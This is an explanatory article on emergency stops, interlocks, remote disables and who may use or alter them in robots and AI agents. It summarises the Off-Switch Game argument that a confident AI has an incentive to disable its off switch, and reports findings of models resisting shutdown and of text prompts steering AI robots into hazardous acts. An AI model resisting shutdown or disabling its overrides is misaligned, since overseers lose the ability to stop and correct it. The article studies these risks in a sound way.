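# Kill switches and overrides in robots and AI agents: locked by the manufacturer or open to the owner

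## What an override is, and whom it might be locked against

An override is any built-in way to stop, disable, limit or change an artificial agent against its current course of action. The agent may be a robot, or a program that books flights or writes code. Overrides range from the red button on a factory robot to a command that a manufacturer sends over the internet. People often call all of them "kill switches", although some limit or change the agent without shutting it down. Manufacturers, owners and regulators disagree about which overrides should resist tampering and which ones the owner should be free to use, change or remove.

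Suppose a woman buys a household care robot for her elderly father, who lives alone. The robot lifts him out of bed, fetches things and hands him his pills. She is its owner, meaning the person or organization that bought the machine. He is its user, and his visiting nurse is a bystander.

The red button on the robot's back is an emergency stop, a control on or near the machine that halts it at once and that anyone present may use. An interlock automatically prevents the machine from running while a safety condition is unmet, so the lifting arms stay still until someone has fastened the sling. The manufacturer can also use a remote disable to shut the robot down from a distance. Behaviour limits, which come from the robot's program or the training of its AI model, restrict what it will do. This robot won't lift anyone heavier than 120 kilograms or give out a pill before it is due. Software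 updates sent over the internet can change much of this overnight.

The manufacturer locks the updates by marking genuine software with a signing key, a secret number, and the robot runs only software that bears the mark. Some manufacturers offer an unlock, an authorised procedure that lets an owner change the robot's software. A part is tamper-resistant if its construction makes unauthorised changes difficult or costly, and tamper-evident if it permits changes but keeps a record or shows a visible sign of them. A lock on the robot also restricts less if the AI inside is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. The daughter could then do as she liked with a copy of the model on her own computer, though the robot in her father's flat would still not run it.

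### Using, altering, excluding

Suppose the daughter asks the manufacturer for "access to the kill switch". She may want the power to use it, by pressing the button or sending the stop command. She may want the power to alter it, for example by raising the weight limit or removing the remote disable. Or she may want the power to exclude other people from using it. She might block the manufacturer's disabling command, or cover the red button because her father gets confused at night and could stop the machine while he is half out of bed.

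A person can easily have one of these powers without the other. The robot as sold stops every time the daughter presses the button, even if she can't rewrite the software behind it. Similarly, a train passenger can pull the emergency brake without having any right to refit the brakes. So a manufacturer that assures its customers they are "always in control" may be right that they can use the override but wrong if it means they can alter it. The manufacturer, by contrast, can change what the robot does through an update, but has nobody in the room to press the button when an arm comes down on someone's foot.

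Of the three, the power to alter tends to include the other two. Whoever can rewrite the software can often make a button do nothing, or make it work for only one person. But if the emergency stop cuts power to the motors at once through its own wiring, no software update can change it, although someone with physical access to the wiring still can. Another category of stop keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest, and may depend on software to bring it to rest.

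The power to exclude others from using an override gets less attention, though manufacturers exercise it all the time. An update is an override, and a company that keeps the signing key to itself prevents everyone else from issuing updates.

### Targets and beneficiaries

An override may be locked against the owner, an outsider or the agent itself. The owner might be a daughter who wants to lift the robot's limit on pills. An outsider might be a burglar who wants to disable the robot for an hour, or an intruder in the manufacturer's network who could send the disabling command to every robot of that model at once. The agent is the robot's own software, which might act to prevent anyone from stopping it.

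The list of people a lock protects is different. It may protect an owner whose father depends on the machine, by preventing strangers from switching it off. It may protect bystanders, such as a nurse standing next to a robot, by preventing anyone from removing the robot's force limit. It may protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, and protect its trade secrets and perhaps its subscription income. Some people would add the agent to the list. The father may come to treat the robot as a companion, and some people will ask for a lock against erasing a conscious-seeming machine, meaning one that behaves in ways that lead people to think it has feelings or experiences, whether or not it has any.

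A single lock usually has several targets and several beneficiaries. The robot's software checks for a valid signature, which neither the daughter nor the burglar can produce, so the lock protects her from intruders and also protects the manufacturer from her. A company that defends the lock by talking about hackers has justified only the first of these effects.

### Why the agent is on the list

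Owners and outsiders might clearly tamper with an override, but it is less obvious that the agent itself might. One argument is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A common reply is that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it with an urge to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, takes the argument seriously and examines the reply with a small mathematical model.

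The game has one human and one robot. The robot's program is evaluating an action, such as lifting the father out of his chair, which has some value U to the human. The program has only probabilities for U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the switch. The program ranks these options by their expected value to the human. An "incentive" in this model means only that one option has a higher expected value than another, and it does not require fear or a wish to live.

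Now suppose that the human knows U and chooses well. She lets the action go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. On average that is E[max(U,0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without the human, the best the robot can do is to pick the better of acting and switching off on the strength of its average estimate, which yields max(E[U],0). The central result is that

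E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0).

The proof is that max(U,0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the program assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

For example, U might be +10 with probability 0.6, because the father wants to get up and is fit to, and −10 with probability 0.4, because he has hurt his hip and the robot's sensors have missed it. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to a human who knows whether the father's hip is hurt has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the expected harm that the human prevents, 0.4 × 10.

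The result reverses when the program is certain of its objective. If it assigns probability 1 to U = +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something whenever the human might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot this certain does best by waiting only if the human is perfectly rational. Because people are not, a sufficiently confident program scores higher by disabling the switch. This is the reason to include the agent on the list, even if it has no survival instinct.

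The robot's doubt is not always enough to justify deferring, either. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the case is good or bad. In the example, deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. The paper's own illustration is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. According to the paper, the same argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. For a care robot, then, the father's bad hip is no reason to take the stop button away from him, but severe confusion might be.

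For beliefs about U that follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the net gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the real value of the action. The second is the loss from being overruled if the human pressed the switch at random. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

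Making a robot less sure of what its customer wants makes it defer more readily, but can also make it less useful. A care robot that asked before every movement would be easy to correct but not worth buying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who, like most manufacturers, programs a robot for a customer the designer has never met. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty about what customers want. Adding more uncertainty than that reduces the robot's value, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

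In this model, the robot's deference is a property of its software, so the locks against different parties are connected. A daughter who can alter the program may get tired of the robot's questions and raise its confidence. She would then, very likely without meaning to, weaken its incentive to leave the stop button alone. This is a better argument for restricting owners than most, but it covers only the parts of the software on which the deference depends.

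It is still a toy model, with a single decision and the human's choice as the robot's only source of information about U. The paper warns that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. For actual systems, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading AI models resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that most results for twelve other models in the same experiments may count against a widespread tendency to resist.

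### When two people hold the switch

In the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that one well-informed human holds the switch and that the robot's program serves that human's interests. They leave the complication of a second human to future work. The care robot has that complication from the day it is sold, because the daughter has the button and the manufacturer can disable the robot remotely.

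The two often want the same thing. The manufacturer may learn from other households that a battery is prone to catch fire, and disable the robot before the daughter knows about the danger. In that case, deferring to the manufacturer serves the household better than deferring to her. But the manufacturer may also disable the robot for reasons unrelated to whether lifting her father is good for him, such as her having stopped paying for a subscription or its no longer wishing to support that model.

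The earlier arithmetic applies when the program values outcomes for the household but only the manufacturer holds the switch. If the manufacturer's decisions are no better than a coin toss for the household, e is 0.5 and deferring is worth 1, against 2 for acting at once. The robot then has an incentive to bypass the remote disable, and loses it only if the manufacturer's decisions suit the household more than 60% of the time. If the daughter has a reliable switch of her own, worth 6, a manufacturer's veto for unrelated reasons can only reduce that value. A veto in one case out of five lowers it to 4.8.

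If the program valued outcomes for the manufacturer instead, the daughter's button would be the nuisance. The mathematics doesn't settle whose interests U should measure. Someone has to decide that before the sale, and at present the manufacturer writes the program. An agent that defers to "the human" therefore doesn't necessarily defer to its owner, and if a robot does serve her faithfully, the manufacturer may want to lock its own remote disable against that robot.

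### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

Legislators took up kill switches in robots at about the same time. In its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive. Parliament called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", but did not specify which humans.

An annex contained a charter with model "licences" for designers and users. Under the designers' licence, designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", so far as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The users' licence forbids modifying a robot to enable it to function as a weapon, but mentions no other modification. The daughter could raise the lifting limit without breaching that clause, although a separate one forbids any use that contravenes ethical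 or legal principles.

Other parts of the resolution lean towards openness. Members stressed the importance of lawful reverse-engineering. For people who rely on vital devices such as robotic prostheses, they recommended independent trusted bodies that could continue repairs and software updates after the original supplier stopped. They also suggested obliging manufacturers to deposit their design instructions, including source code, with these bodies. In the next paragraph they warned that someone might hack or switch off a system integrated into a patient's body, and asked that protecting such systems be a priority. A care robot is not part of the patient's body, but his daughter likewise worries that the supplier will abandon the machine and that a stranger will get into it.

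The resolution was not binding, and the Commission could decline to follow it if it gave reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained. In the debate before the vote, summarised in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Commissioner Carlos Moedas pointed out that EU legislation on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The model licences stayed in the annex to a recommendation. The request for liability rules got further before it failed. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, Parliament called for such rules again in 2020, and the Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided that December not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy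 Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

A duty to provide a stop control did enter EU law through the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Whoever has the task of oversight, who need not be the owner, can use the control but gets no right under the article to alter it.

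Even this duty may not apply directly to the care robot. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a notice from a French occupational-safety body, says the package exempts machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. If the robot counts as machinery, its requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation alone. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the European Commission has yet to set the relevant health and safety requirements.

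## Emergency stops and safety interlocks

Engineers have put red emergency stop buttons on machines for decades, and most robots use the same design. On a typical factory arm, a small current runs through two sets of electrical contacts behind the button to a safety relay, a simple device that monitors the current. Pressing the button breaks the current, and the relay then opens two heavy switches, wired one after the other, on the supply to the motors. The motors lose power and springs clamp brakes onto the joints. Cutting the cable also stops the robot, because it runs only while current flows through the circuit. Because there are two switches, the arm still stops if one of them has welded shut.

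Newer robots often do the last step electronically. MiR's *Types of stop*, part of a mobile robot's manual, describes a button that switches off transistors inside the machine. MiR distinguishes this from a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers and which can end by itself after two seconds.

The emergency stop circuit acts on the motors but does not change the software's plans. *Releasing the emergency stop*, a University of Hertfordshire guide to a research robot for household help, warns that a robot that was driving somewhere may still have its destination set and may head there as soon as someone reactivates it. On this robot, the stop also triggers when a person steps too close or when the wireless stop button loses its connection.

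Manufacturers differ in how much they let owners change the emergency stop. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes an emergency unit with small switches inside the robot, which the owner can set so that a stop halts the wheels, cuts power to attached devices or turns off the whole robot. Opentrons' *Emergency Stop Pendant*, by contrast, describes a laboratory robot that the owner isn't supposed to run without a working stop button.

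### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt without further control. In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power can move.

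Manuals rarely name the stop category, but readers can often guess it. Agilent's *Stopping the robot in an emergency* describes a laboratory robot whose red button cuts the power, which sounds like category 0. In Agilent's *Stopping the robot motors*, a software command slows another robot's arm, stops it and then cuts power to the motors, as in category 1. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot whose drive motors stop at once but keep their torque so that it doesn't slide down a slope. If the motors need power to hold that torque, this is a category 2 stop and wouldn't qualify as an emergency stop under IEC 60204-1, although it may well be safer on a ramp.

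The best category depends on what the machine is doing. If the care robot has the father halfway out of bed, a category 0 stop is dangerous unless the brakes hold the arms in place. A category 1 stop could lower him first, but only if the electronics keep working for a few more seconds. No stop takes effect instantly. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of a four-legged robot to allow up to about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and more on slopes.

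### Why the circuit is separate from the AI model

Any of these circuits can fail. ISO 13849-1, the international standard on the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades them by how rarely they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working when someone needs it. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
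|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The weakest circuit at level d has about one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of running day and night. This is an average across many machines, and no robot will last that long. A manufacturer with 10,000 such robots in continuous use should expect about 88 dangerous failures a year. A failure can hurt someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone has noticed the fault.

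Engineers calculate these rates from the known lifetimes of the parts, the duplication in the circuit and the share of faults that its self-tests catch. Nobody has comparable figures for a large AI model. A model that decided once a second whether the robot should stop, and was wrong once in a million decisions, would fail about every 278 hours, or roughly every twelve days. To reach even the bottom of level d, it could be wrong only once in 3.6 billion decisions.

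People can provoke a model's errors, so the errors aren't random either. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used text alone to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things, although the same systems easily rejected openly malicious commands. He concludes that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robots' arms cannot enter.

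A separate circuit also limits the damage when an agent's program scores higher by staying on, the incentive described in the previous section, because the agent cannot affect a hard-wired relay through software. It could still back up against a wall so that nobody could reach the button. Someone must also be willing to press the button, and some people hesitate when a robot pleads to stay on.

The separation is becoming less clean, however. A relay can detect that a button is down, but a robot that stops by itself for people needs sensors and software to detect them. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia argues that a robot's safety computer and the computer that runs its tasks need to exchange information often. Some automatic safety functions can still be certified to a performance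 level. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that all the safety functions of its robot arm, which slows down or changes its behaviour when objects come near, were certified to level d. The claim comes from the company's own press release, and measuring the distance to an object is probably much easier to verify than recognising a person. Automatic detection is still an addition to the red button, which should keep working when the detection fails.

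### Robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power works well as an emergency stop for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections. If the power is cut and brakes lock its joints, it topples like a pole. A pole with its weight a metre above the ground, leaning by one degree, hits the floor in less than two seconds. If the joints go slack instead, the robot crumples and may not land where it stood.

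Some of these machines now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), Mint reports. "It can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, a safety engineer, told the paper. Humanoid makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots, but few of the robots work right next to people yet. In Brandt's *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, the technology chief of Universal Robots treats a fall by anything over 30 kilograms as a physical hazard. He adds that such robots may have to meet level e in some settings. The physics supports him, though he has an interest in the comparison because his company sells robot arms that don't walk.

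The usual emergency stop can itself cause an injury. The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop, in which the robot sits down before the power is cut, so that it has a much shorter distance to fall. Agility Robotics has built something close to this into Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid it unveiled in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by moving away, stopping or sitting down.

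A humanoid needs working motors and a charged battery to sit down, so it can't do this when the power has failed. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that his company's 176-pound humanoid first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint, and otherwise collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Dexmate, a Californian company, uses a heavy wheeled base, which holds the battery, instead of legs. *After Operation Completion*, from the humanoid maker Fourier, tells users to press the emergency stop when the robot is about to fall. This won't prevent the fall, but it may keep the limbs from thrashing on the way down.

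Until recently no international safety standard dealt with robots that can fall over when they lose power. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, leaves out factories. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which under ISO's definition means that they need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. The definition doesn't require arms, a head or a particular number of legs. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* that the industry could hardly agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee grouped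 the machines by whether they fall over when the power goes.

The standard is still a draft at ISO stage 30.20, where the committee's members comment on a first full text. Franklin said in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they aimed to publish around May 2028, which she called quick for a standard. DIN, the German standards body, began a parallel project in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. A second part is planned on fitting such robots into workplaces.

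None of this would cover a walking robot in the father's flat. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. Prather says in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards organisation ASTM, that existing standards overlook both dynamic stability and people with no training. Both problems would affect an elderly man living alone with a humanoid. Research isn't filling the gap quickly either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards.

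### The AI Act's "safe state"

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state". Almost any halt is safe for a program that ranks job applicants, but switching off the power may be the least safe option for a robot on two legs. The article doesn't define "safe state", and it doesn't require a separate circuit or a performance level, so a software command could satisfy it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that factory engineers should approve in advance the states a robot may end up in when it loses its authorisation to act. Makers of walking robots could usefully do the same.

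Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and the later one is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Because machinery is exempt, Article 14 may govern more software than robots.

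### A robot whose maker publishes how to stop it

A stop that anyone present may use does little to help people who don't know where it is. Aldebaran's *PEPPER* explains to owners that the stop button on Pepper, a humanoid robot often used to greet visitors, is pressed through a soft cover. A visitor who hasn't read the page might never find the button.

Satyress, a Californian company, advertises the weaknesses of its rescue robot, ThreeHalves, on its website. The robot has horns and four legs, stands more than six feet tall and can carry chainsaws. According to ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a repost of a Newsweek article, the site describes brakes and locking pins that immobilise the robot if a system fails, and shared air reservoirs that a person can pierce to stop it. According to the site, the robot also has trouble with ordinary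 doorways and can't turn round in some narrow hallways. Customers can order larger horns to keep it from getting through pedestrian doors.

The same information would help a vandal or a thief. But providing it seems worthwhile for a machine with chainsaws, since a bystander in danger needs to know at once how to stop it, and a vandal could probably work it out anyway. Piercing a reservoir also leaves a hole, which makes tampering evident. ThreeHalves is weak evidence that the approach works, because Satyress isn't developing it as an autonomous robot and some people online suspect that the whole thing is an art project.

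### Interlocks, and how often people defeat them

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger, whereas an interlock acts automatically. On a milling machine, a switch on the guard door feeds the same kind of relay as the emergency stop button. When the door opens, the relay stops the machine and prevents it from restarting. If the tool takes several seconds to spin down, a bolt can keep the door shut until the tool stops. The care robot's sling interlock works on the same principle.

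People are usually more tempted to disable an interlock than an emergency stop, because an interlock gets in the way every working day and an emergency stop does nothing until they press it. The best-known study of how people defeat safeguards is *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), from Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about two thirds of them from safety inspectors and workplace safety specialists, and the rest from other people attending training courses. In metalworking firms, inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire about each of 202 machines on which they had found a defeated safeguard.

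The 940 respondents estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated nearly 37% of protective devices. The workplace safety specialists among them estimated just under a third. The 37% is an average of informed guesses, but others have since repeated it as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) treats it as something the study had "shown", and so does the insurers' own later survey. The 202 machines can't be used to check the figure, because the inspectors chose them for having a defeated safeguard.

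Respondents attributed nearly a quarter of all workplace accidents to defeated safeguards, but this too was only an estimate. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, but Apfeld and colleagues caution that the defeated safeguards did not cause all of them, and they had no comparison group of machines with intact safeguards. Running a press with its guard disabled very likely does harm, but how much remains uncertain.

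The newer figures come from DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, an online survey that the insurers' umbrella association ran between 2020 and 2022. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety specialists, estimated that 27.2% of all machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. About a quarter knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard in a firm they worked for or looked after. The drop from 37% doesn't prove an improvement, because the earlier question was about devices in one industry and this one was about machines in all industries. The sample also wasn't random, since people chose to take part after seeing the survey at trade fairs, in magazines or on social media. However, 57% of respondents thought the practice had become rarer over ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had become more common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) mentions about 10,000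 injuries a year from defeated safeguards in Germany, which is best treated as another estimate.

### Why they do it

Operators defeat safeguards partly out of recklessness, but also because the safeguards get in the way of their work. Operators in the 2006 study rated the danger from the defeated safeguard at an average of 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. When Apfeld and colleagues asked about reasons, 43% of the answers in the general questionnaire concerned saving time. Operators also complained that guards blocked their view of the work, and more than 9% said they couldn't do the job at all with the safeguard in place.

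In one of the study's cases, a machining centre from 2001, which met the relevant safety standard, finished large moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The operator had to bring the cutter up to the workpiece by eye, and couldn't see well enough through the closed door. With the door open, the machine's set-up mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions a minute, but at anything below 5,000, contact with the metal would destroy the cutter. Nobody could do the work in the safe mode the designer had provided, so the operator defeated the interlock.

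This was common. Of 100 machines with safeguards defeated in automatic operation, 60 had no safe way of making the necessary manual interventions. For set-up and other special tasks, 63 of 82 had none. An earlier chapter of the report gives only 30 to 40%, perhaps because its figure is a share of all 202 machines. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, written for the German insurers, goes further and blames most defeats on deficiencies in the machine's protective concept.

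Some of the people who defeat safeguards, and whom a lock is meant to keep out, work for the manufacturer. In 19 cases in the 2006 study, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard, and in ten the means of doing so had come with the machine. In the newer survey, 21% of respondents knew of cases in which a manufacturer's staff had defeated a safeguard during installation or servicing. Some employers tolerate the practice too. Half the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. In firms that had tolerated this at least once, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% where supervisors did not tolerate it. The owner may gain from the extra output while an employee takes the risk, which is a good reason not to leave interlocks to the owner's discretion.

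### Does a harder lock make a safer machine?

ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, addresses people's reasons for defeating them as well as the means. Its predecessor, EN 1088, concentrated on preventing people from bypassing an interlock by hand or with a readily available object. ISO 14119 keeps that requirement, but it also has designers review the machine's tasks and operating modes and ask whether defeating the interlock would make a job faster, easier or possible at all. If so, they should first remove the incentive, for instance by adding a mode that allows the task at a safe speed. They add obstacles only for the incentive that remains. They can mount the switch out of reach or out of sight, fasten it so that it is hard to remove, use coded parts that are hard to substitute, or have the control system check whether the door's signals are plausible.

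Manufacturers have some reason to make safeguards harder to defeat. In the 2006 study, defeating one took about 12 minutes on average, and three quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. Some of those people would presumably have given up if it had taken two hours. Apfeld and colleagues recommend making safeguards take more effort to defeat wherever that is practical. In the later survey, 53.5% of respondents thought that safeguards which are harder to defeat would help, compared with 41.5% for safeguards that are easier to use.

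How people respond to a harder lock depends on whether they can do the job without breaking it. Apfeld and colleagues expect that if a machine works only with its safeguard defeated, extra measures will merely change how people defeat it. They also suspect that manufacturers unsure how to meet the EU's 1995 machinery rules "walled up" their machines, which gave people new reasons to open them. EU law still requires guards that aren't easy to bypass, now through the Machinery Regulation.

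An interlock that is harder to defeat could even make machines less safe. In a made-up example with 100 machines, if the interlock is easy to defeat and restore, 20 operators might disable it for ten minutes a day, which adds up to 200 unprotected minutes. If it takes hours to defeat, perhaps only five operators will bother, but they won't restore it afterwards. Five machines unprotected for an eight-hour shift add up to 2,400 minutes, and people who don't know about the change may walk up to them. The example understates the risk of the easy interlock, because it assumes that operators restore it promptly. Most operators in the 2006 study could have restored the safeguard quickly, but in 69% of cases they didn't do so for automatic operation.

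In the later survey, 45% of respondents thought that people often or constantly defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, but only 15% thought the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine without a physical barrier. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices being less of a nuisance. They may also be harder to defeat, and the survey results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

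A more permissive mode is not a complete answer either. Some machines have a mode for watching the work with reduced protection, and Apfeld and colleagues found that operators often misused it. Even so, when an interlock makes the work impossible, making it harder to bypass does not necessarily make the machine safer. If the father's nurse has to move the robot's arms before she can fasten the sling, the manufacturer should give her a slow mode that runs only while she holds a button. Without it, she will find a way to make the robot register the sling as fastened, and the robot will then lift whether or not it is.

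## Remote disabling by the manufacturer

An operator has to be at the machine to defeat an interlock, but a manufacturer can stop a connected machine from another continent. The owner may not learn this until the machine won't start. Manufacturers usually build a remote disable in one of three ways, which behave very differently when the network fails, the company closes or an outsider gains access.

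### Commands, permits and servers

The most direct way for a manufacturer to disable a machine remotely is to send it a command. The machine receives the command through an open connection to the manufacturer's server or through a radio receiver. Someone at the company selects the machine by its serial number and sends the command. Software on the machine should check that the command is genuine. It then stores a setting that keeps the motors off, even after a restart, until another command or a repair clears it.

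With a periodic permission, the manufacturer can disable a robot by not renewing its permit, without sending it anything. The server issues the permit, a small file that is valid for perhaps 30 days, and the robot requests a new one every day. If the latest permit runs out, the software stops the robot.

Other machines depend on a server for their ordinary work. A talking robot might record a child's question and send it to the company's computers, where an AI model composes an answer for the robot to play. Shutting down the server disables such a robot, even if nobody designed a disabling feature into it.

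| | The network fails | The company closes | An outsider gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The machine keeps running, out of the manufacturer's reach | Working machines keep working, but disabled ones may stay disabled | The outsider can disable one machine or all of them |
| Periodic permission | The machine runs until its permit expires | Every machine stops within one permit period | The outsider can refuse permits or, with the signing key, issue them |
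| Dependence on a server | The machine at once loses whatever the server does for it | The loss is permanent | The outsider can stop the machine or change what it does |

A thief can keep a stolen robot offline, so the manufacturer's command to disable it may never arrive. A permit eventually stops that robot too, but it also stops the robots of honest owners who lose their connection. With a 30-day permit, the father's care robot would keep working through almost any internet outage, and a thief could use it for about 30 days. A one-day permit would limit the thief to about a day, but it might leave the father stuck in bed on the second morning of a broadband fault. The longer permit is surely better here, since broadband fails more often than care robots are stolen.

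A permit also has an expiry date, so the robot can warn the household a week ahead, whereas a command to disable it can arrive at any moment, even when the father is halfway out of bed. A sensible design would finish that lift and then block any more.

### The vacuum cleaner that stopped reporting

An engineer who publishes as Harishankar noticed that his iLife A11, a robot vacuum costing about $300, was constantly sending logs and usage data to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers receiving this data but not those delivering software updates. Some days later, the vacuum wouldn't turn on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, the service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back. It worked at his home for a few days, then failed again. This happened several times until the centre refused to take it.

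Harishankar then took the vacuum apart. He drove the motors with his own software, which showed that the hardware worked. He also found a command in the vacuum's logs with a timestamp matching the moment it had stopped, and when he reversed the command's effect, the vacuum started again. His post, *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, accuses the manufacturer of disabling the vacuum because he had blocked the data collection. Hackaday's *Robot Phone Home or Else* (2025) and Tom's Hardware repeat this as fact, although his findings do not fully establish it.

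The command therefore very probably caused the failure, and because the machine failed repeatedly at home, the connection with the blocking is unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody can tell from a timestamp who sent a command or why. Harishankar left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement of 'compliance'". A server might, for example, automatically retire any machine that stops reporting, under a rule meant for faulty machines. Neither Hackaday nor Tom's Hardware carries a reply from iLife.

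Even on the most innocent explanation, the company treated Harishankar badly. If the vacuum had to report to its maker to run, the company could have told him so, and the service centre could have checked whether it was reporting. A vacuum can also clean without reporting. Harishankar's now runs offline, and *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a mode in which DJI's Romo 2 keeps working offline.

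### The mower with a hidden way in

The evidence against Yarbo is stronger, because the company has accepted the main findings. Yarbo sells a $5,000 yard robot that weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and can mow grass or clear snow. In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris disclosed that every one of these robots had a remote-access channel for the company's support staff. NIST's *CVE-2026-7413 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes the channel as undocumented. Owners couldn't turn it off in the settings, and neither a factory reset nor ordinary software updates removed it.

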